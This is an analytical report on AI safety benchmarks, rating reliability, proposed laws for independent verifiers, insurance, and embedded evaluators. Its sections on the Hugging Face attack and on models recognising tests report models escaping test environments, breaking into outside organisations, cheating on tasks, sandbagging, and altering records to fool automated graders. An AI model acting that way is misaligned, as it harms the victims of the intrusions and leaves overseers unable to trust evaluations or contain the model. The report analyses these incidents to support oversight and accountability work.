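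*SSP-Bench* (2026) found that agreement between safety rankings depended on what the tests measured. It ranked models by how well they refused newly generated attack prompts, then compared the result with a combined score from nine existing tests. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.044. The correlation rose to 0.851 when the comparison used only the existing tests that also measured refusal under attack. The combined score had included content moderation tests on which the strictest models did badly. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models, for example, refused 98 to 99 per cent of the attack prompts but scored only about 42 per cent on one moderation test.

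Tests that claim to measure the same thing can also disagree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Tests of the same ability, such as reasoning, generally ranked the models similarly, but tests that shared a safety label often did not. Among tests of refusal, among tests of bias, and among tests of unsafe content detection, many correlations were near or below zero.

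Desai and colleagues also looked at tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal together. How a test was scored explained more of the pattern of agreement between tests than its subject did. Tests in which an AI judge marks free-text answers tended to agree with one another regardless of subject. Once the researchers controlled for whether a test used an AI judge, tests on the same subject were no more likely to agree than tests on different subjects. They caution that low correlations need not mean the tests are badly made, because a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and others supported their work.

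One result supports the Artificial Analysis index's use of OR-Bench to measure over-refusal. OR-Bench agreed much more closely with other over-refusal tests than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. But models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on over-refusal, so a single number that combines the two hides this trade-off.

Even one benchmark may measure several things. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five public tests so that readers could compare models on the same basis. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o had no published result on any of the five. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the four that seem to measure refusal of harmful requests. On three of them, models passed 92 to 94 per cent of the items on average, so those tests can barely separate current models.

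The fourth, HarmBench, still separates models, but along more than one scale. Stewart and colleagues used 80 per cent of the results from 81 models to predict the rest. A statistical model that assumed three separate abilities (refusing direct requests, refusing requests set in a longer scenario, and declining to reproduce copyrighted text) predicted better than any that assumed a single refusal ability. Rankings also depend on the mix of questions. A quarter of the usable items concern copyright and only 14 per cent concern chemical or biological harm, so a model could gain several places by refusing more requests for copyrighted song lyrics.

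Agents show even less agreement. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement at all. They found a W of 0.10. Four random rankings would give about 0.25 on average, so the result is no better than chance. For m rankings, the average rank correlation between pairs is

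(mW − 1) / (m − 1)

which here is about −0.2. The four benchmarks cover three different kinds of risk, including misuse and hidden instructions from attackers, so scope could explain much of this. A company choosing an agent would still get four different answers about which model is safest.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

The BenchRisk project tries to measure how likely a benchmark is to mislead its users. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could fail, along with 196 precautions. Each possible failure starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity that the researchers estimate. A benchmark earns points for each precaution in place. For example, the researchers gave a severity of 0.8 to letting developers run a test as often as they like. Restricting access cuts the likelihood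 by 70 per cent, which earns 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56 points.

All 26 benchmarks carried significant risk on at least one of five dimensions. They generally scored worst on longevity, which is how well a test stays useful once developers know about it. Only two scored above 28 out of 100, and both keep important material private. Academic researchers usually publish their test questions so that others can check the work, but this also lets developers train on the questions.

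AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, received BenchRisk's highest overall score, 74. The two share an author, which McGregor and colleagues disclose. BenchRisk also shares authors with two other benchmarks, which scored only 49 and 41, so McGregor and colleagues did not favour every benchmark they had ties to. But AILuminate's designers had the same concerns as BenchRisk's, so it would probably score well even with completely honest scoring.

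BenchRisk also depends on judgement. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. BenchRisk's scores showed no significant relationship with those of BetterBench, an earlier project that rates how well researchers design and document benchmarks. McGregor and colleagues explain that the two projects measure different things, and safety raters could give the same explanation for their own disagreements. Neither result shows whether users of a highly rated benchmark make better decisions.

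### Scores and later incidents

No published study appears to have tested whether AI safety scores predict later incidents, so it is unknown whether models with worse scores cause more harm. Cyber risk scores have had at least a few such tests, including a comparison of hospitals that did and did not have breaches.

The closest evidence on whether commercial safety ratings predict harm is about benchmarks in general, not the ratings themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It describes error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. It also cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

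*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does. MLCommons acknowledges this limit in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which says that AILuminate uses artificial prompts and that a good grade means a model presents no more risk than a group of reference models, not that it is free of risk. Later incidents could therefore be used to test whether models with better grades cause less harm, but not whether a grade corresponds to a particular amount of harm.

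### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious AI incident of 2026 for which there is a detailed public account began during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI ran the models in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet and switched off some safeguards to reveal their full ability. The models looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. Without being told to, they got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the model-hosting site Hugging Face.

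OpenAI attributes most of the attack to an internal research model that it did not intend to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, also took part. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

No public rating covered the unreleased model, and none available before the attack appears to have tested GPT-5.6 Sol for this kind of failure. F5's leaderboard measures how easily an attacker can manipulate a model, but in this case the models carried out the attack. The table shows how closely the other ratings' tests matched this failure.

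| Rating | Published | Closest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | July 2026 | Company practices, including whether outside testing came before internal use |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | 29 July 2026 | Resistance to users who seek help with weapons or cyberattacks |
| Arena's Alignment Index | October 2026 | Actions that users did not request |
| Gray Swan's tracker | 1 December 2026 | Cheating by agents on ordinary tasks |
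| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | 1 December 2026 | Refusal of harmful requests, with malicious tool use left for later |

About two weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol helped break into Hugging Face, FAR.AI published tests in which the model withstood every attack. This result does not conflict with the break-in, because *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* defines safeguards as barriers against people who deliberately seek dangerous output. But readers would have been badly misled if they took "most secure" to mean "safest".

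Gray Swan's cheating benchmark comes closest to measuring the failure, but it uses ordinary tasks. OpenAI found that agents could be more likely to join the attack when their tasks were harder and they had more room to reason. A model that rarely cheats on an easy task might therefore still cheat after hours of work on an impossible one. *AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter about the attack, mentions recent evaluations that suggested GPT-5.6 Sol was especially prone to cheating, so some warning signs existed outside the leaderboards.

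OpenAI itself had much better evidence. Its agents had been leaving each other messages through an internal software service since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about one of these evaluations, and staff decided they did not need to stop it. An outside evaluator with access to those records might have rated the danger correctly, but a leaderboard that tests released models could not have done so.

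### Why the link with harm is hard to test

Events in the weeks after the attack showed that companies detect and report incidents unevenly. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that the attack had affected more outside organisations than OpenAI first said. Anthropic then searched its own records and, according to the Center for AI Safety, found that several Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments as early as April.

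Any study that relies on public incident reports will tend to penalise companies that investigate and disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two best grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, but a simple count of known incidents would rank them below companies with worse grades. Those companies may have had similar incidents and never looked for them, or found them and not disclosed them.

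Researchers also rarely know how much people use each model. Suppose model A causes 30 incidents in 3 billion sessions, while model B causes 10 in 200 million. A has three times as many incidents, but B's rate is five times as high, at one in 20 million sessions compared with one in 100 million for A. Ranking the models by incident count alone would put them in the wrong order.

Models also leave the market quickly. If a model causes one serious incident a year on average and its developer replaces it after four months, it has about a 72 per cent chance of causing none in that time. A rater could combine several versions from the same developer, but that would test a rating of the developer more than a rating of any model.

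The same model can be much safer in one product than in another. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise computer systems during the security evaluation. Adding ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. A bare model's score may therefore be a poor predictor of incidents in the finished product, and testing the product would not have shown how the model that attacked Hugging Face would behave.

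### Models that recognise tests

Scores are also less informative if models detect that they are being tested and behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models performed worse in evaluations than in other settings, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. A model that sandbags in a test of dangerous abilities will look less dangerous than it is.

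OpenAI's investigation adds evidence from outside such experiments. During the security evaluation, its models plainly took account of being graded, sometimes trying to erase or alter their records so that the automated grader would not notice they had cheated. They discussed this openly in their written reasoning, and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. The attempts failed to change the records that OpenAI's graders and monitors relied on.

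Test recognition can distort a safety ranking if it improves some models' behaviour in tests more than others'. Suppose model X misbehaves in 10 per cent of ordinary sessions, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in only 2 per cent of tests. Model Y misbehaves in 5 per cent of ordinary sessions and never recognises a test, so it also misbehaves in 5 per cent of tests. The ranking would put X first even though it is twice as likely to misbehave in use. More capable models are probably better at recognising tests, so the error could favour the models that can do the most damage.

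Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use. OpenAI's models behaved far worse in the security evaluation than the company's later experiments suggest they would in ChatGPT, because the evaluation removed safeguards and set tasks that may have been impossible. Raters can reduce both kinds of bias by making tests resemble real work. They can also publish how often each model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test.

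### A feasible validation study

Researchers could test ratings against common, moderately harmful incidents without waiting for a catastrophe. Each rater would deposit its scores for about 30 named model versions with a neutral body before the study began. This would stop raters from adjusting their formulas to fit the results, as SecurityScorecard adjusted its formula to fit past breaches. With 30 models, a study would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rank correlation of 0.5 between scores and incidents.

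The researchers would also define in advance what counts as an incident. The definition might cover an agent that deletes data without permission, enters a system outside its task or falsely reports that it has finished. Software could screen a random sample of sessions from each model, and reviewers who did not know the model or its scores would check the flagged sessions. They should also check some unflagged ones, since FAR.AI's software missed a third of successful attacks in biology. Searching every model's sessions equally hard would remove the advantage companies gain by not looking for problems.

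Developers would need to supply the number of sessions in each product and describe the safeguards that were active. If a typical model has one incident in 1,000 sessions, a sample of 20,000 sessions would contain about 20 incidents. At that sample size, a study of 30 models would need 600,000 sessions, nearly seven times as many as Arena used for its first Alignment Index. A three-month study could finish before developers replaced most of the models. Cloud companies that host open-weight models could supply the data for those models, although nobody could count private use.

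An outside analyst, paid a fixed fee, should hold the data and publish the result whatever it is. The raters should not see the incident records, just as Bitsight did not see Marsh McLennan's insurance claims. The analyst should also publish the incident rate at each grade, which Marsh McLennan did not do.

The analyst should also test whether a score adds anything to what buyers already know. Desai and colleagues found that some safety tests rank models in much the same order as ordinary ability tests. A safety score might therefore appear to predict incidents only because newer, more capable models make fewer mistakes. Comparing predictions with and without the score, as Hu and colleagues did for cyber ratings, would show whether the safety tests themselves were useful.

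The main difficulty would be getting developers to cooperate. Those that expect a bad result can refuse to take part, and those that agree may be unusually careful, which would leave too little variation to test the ratings properly. The study also would not directly measure very rare harms. If a type of incident happens once in 10 million sessions, finding 20 would take about 200 million sessions for each model. Internal models would be easier to include because their developers already hold the records. For example, while investigating the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched millions of past training and test runs for similar conduct.

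## Laws and bills on private AI verifiers and raters

Outside assessors can now see a developer's records only if the developer agrees, but a law could require access. The main U.S. proposal for such a law is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It would make the largest AI developers hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government to assess how well they manage catastrophic risk. The bill would not regulate public leaderboards, so Arena and Gray Swan could keep rating models without a licence, but they would gain no new access.

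Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House sent the bill to two committees that day and lists no later action. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### Who would have to hire a verifier

The bill sorts developers by the computing power they have used to train a model and by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers in each row of the table also have the duties in the rows above.

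| Developer | Threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None required, but it must report any it used |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Annual audit |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

In the annual audit, an outside auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own published plan for managing catastrophic risk, so a developer with an undemanding plan could pass easily. An IVO would also judge whether the plan is good enough, and its assessment would cover models that the developer uses only internally. OpenAI attributed most of the attack on Hugging Face to a model it had not released.

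The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This is a weakness because, as training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below them.

Each developer would choose its own IVO. Under the bill, a developer may pay its annual auditor, but the payment may not depend on the results, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The provisions on IVOs do not specify who pays, though presumably the developer would, since it hires the IVO. Most of the protection against conflicts of interest would have to come from regulations that do not exist yet.

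### Licences and conflicts of interest

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write those regulations. Licence applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. The regulations would also require IVOs to report their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest.

The bill sets no limit on how much an IVO may earn from one client. If the Under Secretary adopted the 15 per cent threshold used in some other fields, an IVO that worked only for very large developers would need at least seven clients paying similar fees. There may not be many more than seven such companies, so most IVOs would need other income, mostly from outside the AI industry. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that it lacks truly independent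 verification.

Applicants would propose their own tests and methods, subject to the Under Secretary finding them adequate. This would let IVOs improve on one another's methods, but a developer could also pick the IVO with the least demanding ones. The regulations would have to set minimum requirements for assessments, which would limit how much the methods differ. The bill does not say how long a developer must keep its IVO, so an IVO that reports a serious fault could lose the client.

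The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that loses its independence, relies on obsolete methods or has submitted a misleading plan. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified did not meet the required standard, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. That exception would give IVOs a strong reason to report faults in writing. It might also lead them to recommend more than is necessary, as credit rating agencies gave lower ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act made them easier to sue.

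If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue its licensed IVO only for death or serious injury resulting from the IVO's wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, perhaps few organisations would apply for a licence, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But the protection leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for a poor assessment.

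### Reports and the standard of acceptable risk

Developers would have to give their IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not get a finding softened before the government saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would have seven more days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. If the IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could order the developer to stop using the model.

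The developer would publish each report within 30 days. It could remove trade secrets, details of its safeguards and some other sensitive material, but it would have to describe and justify each redaction. The US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who join the scheme, could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction.

The bill is less clear about how an IVO would decide whether a developer is safe enough. It calls risk mitigation acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several specified ways. Suppose a model is worth $50 billion a year to society and the only catastrophe it could cause would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the annual chance of that catastrophe is 1 per cent, because the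 expected loss is $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 10 per cent, because the expected loss rises to $100 billion.

Evidence that could distinguish between those two probabilities may not exist. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training only taught the models to game them. Two honest IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and an IVO that wanted to please its client could easily defend the lower probability.

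### Connecticut, New York and other states

Connecticut has passed a law on independent verification organizations (IVOs). AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes it as a multiyear pilot. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and their certificates would help companies in court without shielding them completely from liability. California's bill SB 813 would have let developers earn such a shield, but it failed this session. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

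The federal bill would require developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) and fine them up to $1 million a day for failing to do so. Connecticut's approach relies on a reward instead, so a company might want a certificate for its value in court even if nobody trusted the IVO that issued it. Thomas McGuire of Moody's had the same worry about bond issuers that needed a rating only to satisfy a regulator.

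Letting companies choose among IVOs adds to the problem. Suppose each of five IVOs has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly certifying a company with poor safeguards. If the company can apply to all five and keep the refusals secret, it has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one certificate. The state could prevent this by making IVOs report every application they receive, including withdrawn ones.

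New York's RAISE Act relies instead on developers' own published safety plans and incident reports, and does not create licensed verifiers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal bill lists the RAISE Act and laws in California and Illinois as targets of a clause that would stop states from imposing their own transparency, third-party auditing and verification duties on developers. Connecticut's pilot might survive because it offers companies a benefit rather than imposing an obligation. But if the federal rules on conflicts of interest were weak, states could not add stricter ones for the verification of catastrophic risk.

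### The case for competing verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of IVOs under the name "regulatory markets". In her model, government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators, which developers must pay for oversight. The policy analyst Dean Ball advocates a version called "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's version into model legislation. Fathom (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification, but Fathom is not a neutral judge because it promotes the idea.

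Supporters point out that legislators and government agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that rules fixed in advance become outdated as the technology changes. They argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology and that competition would push them to keep their methods current.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay the IVOs that certify them, so competition could reward leniency. Only the threat of losing a licence would deter IVOs from being lenient, so the government would have to be able to recognise a lenient assessment. That is difficult to reconcile with the argument that officials know too little to regulate developers directly.

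Hadfield's approach could still work if checking an assessment is much easier than making one. A small team of officials could probably tell whether an IVO ignored evidence or failed to interview key staff. They would find it much harder to tell that the IVO's estimate of the risk of a rare catastrophe was ten times too low. In ordinary years, lenders and investors punished Moody's and S&P very little for lenient ratings, and in AI the equivalent of a wave of defaults may come only once or never.

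### Whether insurers could judge the risk

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims, whereas an IVO under the federal bill would risk only its licence. The insurer would therefore have a financial reason to inspect the developer and charge more for poor safety.

Nobody has claims data on AI catastrophes. Even if 20 developers operated for five years without one and the risk stayed constant, those 100 developer-years would only show with 95 per cent confidence that each developer's annual chance of a catastrophe was below about 3 per cent. The fair premium before costs on a policy that pays $10 billion could therefore be anything from almost nothing to $300 million a year.

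Insurers cover some risks with little loss history. They can rely on engineering studies and near misses, add a large margin for uncertainty and limit how much they will pay. American nuclear operators, for example, buy a limited amount of private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents among themselves, under a federal law that caps their liability. An insurer could use similar methods for AI, but it would depend on the same immature tests as an IVO.

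A cap on the payout creates a different problem, because the insurer does not bear losses above it. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent annual chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and its developer has $10 billion of cover. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $100 million. An inspection programme that costs $60 million a year and halves the risk would save the public an average of $5 billion a year but the insurer only $50 million, so the insurer would not pay for it.

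Price competition could weaken the incentive further, because developers would choose their insurers too. If the annual risk of a claim were 1 per cent, an insurer that charged far too little would still have a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one, and could win customers from more careful insurers throughout.

Insurance is more promising for smaller and more frequent losses, such as when an agent deletes data or breaks into a network. Claims would accumulate within a few years, and insurers could use them to test safety ratings, as Marsh McLennan did with Bitsight's cyber data. Insurers could also hire the evaluators themselves. They would then lose money if an assessment they paid for was too lenient, at least up to the policy limit.

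### Assigned verifiers and pooled payment

A simpler change would be to let the government choose the IVO. Senator Franken proposed something similar for credit ratings, and Koivula and Tlaie's common fund for AI assessments would both select and pay the assessors. The federal bill would already have the Under Secretary collect fees from large developers to run a register of them. Congress could extend the fees to cover assessments, so that an IVO's income would not depend on pleasing a particular developer.

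Critics of assigned credit raters feared that agencies with a guaranteed income would stop trying. The government could reduce this danger for IVOs by having some assessments repeated. The bill would let the Under Secretary require an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, and the text does not appear to limit this work to the original IVO. If a second IVO repeated one assessment in five, chosen at random, an IVO that submitted six reports a year would have a 74 per cent chance of being checked at least once a year. These checks would expose careless work long before any catastrophe did, but not mistakes that both IVOs made because they used the same flawed method.

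### Evaluators already working inside developers

Some developers have given outside evaluators access without a law requiring it. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic is working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture, and the METR team, which has employee-like access. OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. The table shows what each evaluator examines and some limits on its work.

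| Evaluator | Work | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Assesses risks from Anthropic's models and publishes the results | Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings |
| METR, at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that run only |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Tests whether models try to subvert human control | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
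| Transluce, at OpenAI | Reviews OpenAI's internal alignment tests | No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Analyses the inner workings of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest published terms. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026, with access to a few models and their raw written reasoning. OpenAI must approve the staff in advance and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace. It keeps editorial control of its report and can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

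The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. If Transluce found that such a model was likely to break out of its test environment, it could not tell the public, though it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO's report on the same model would go directly to the government.

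Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can report any refusal to confirm.

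Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. METR takes no fee, but it reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free use of them, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This gives developers some leverage over METR.

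Critics say OpenAI's assessors have too little access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees can point out problems that an assessor would not know to look for. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage someone with a complaint. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

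Anthropic gives METR broader access, but its programme has critics as well. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security, Aswad (2026) questions whether the programme will create meaningful oversight. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff for the job, and that their social ties to AI companies would probably require it to withdraw under the independence rules that accountants follow. The same ties might make it hard for METR to get a licence under the FRONTIER Act, which requires independence from the whole industry. A strict reading of that requirement could exclude many of the people who best understand frontier models.

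Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum conditions for outside evaluations. If every evaluator did this, readers could compare developers' terms and see which are most restrictive. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and even when restrictions are disclosed, the developer still decides which evaluators get access and when their work ends.

### Europe's rules for sustainability raters

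None of these schemes covers a company that publishes scores on its own initiative. A law could cover such companies, as the European Union's Regulation 2024/3005 does for ESG raters. The regulation has applied since 2 July 2026 and covers unsolicited ratings too.

An ESG rater based in the EU needs authorisation from ESMA, which can withdraw it. Small raters can use a lighter regime for up to three years. A rater may not sell consulting, auditing or credit ratings from the same legal entity. It must also publish information about its methods and, if it combines environmental, social and governance factors in one score, disclose the weight of each.

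Similar rules for AI would affect most of the commercial raters. Gray Swan would probably have to separate its public tracker from its work for developers, and F5 would have to publish the weights behind its security score. However, the separate entities could still have the same owner, who would profit from both. Disclosure of methods would also have to include unpublished results, such as those of private model variants on Arena.

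A law like this would be harder to pass in the United States. American courts have often treated credit ratings as constitutionally protected opinions, so a law requiring raters to get a licence before publishing a safety leaderboard would probably face a legal challenge. Congress could avoid some of that difficulty by regulating how federal agencies use ratings when they buy AI, for example by requiring agencies to accept scores only from raters that disclose their clients.

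The European rules also let raters choose their own methods. An authorised rater may still be wrong, and a similar law for AI would not by itself give raters the incident records they need to test their scores.
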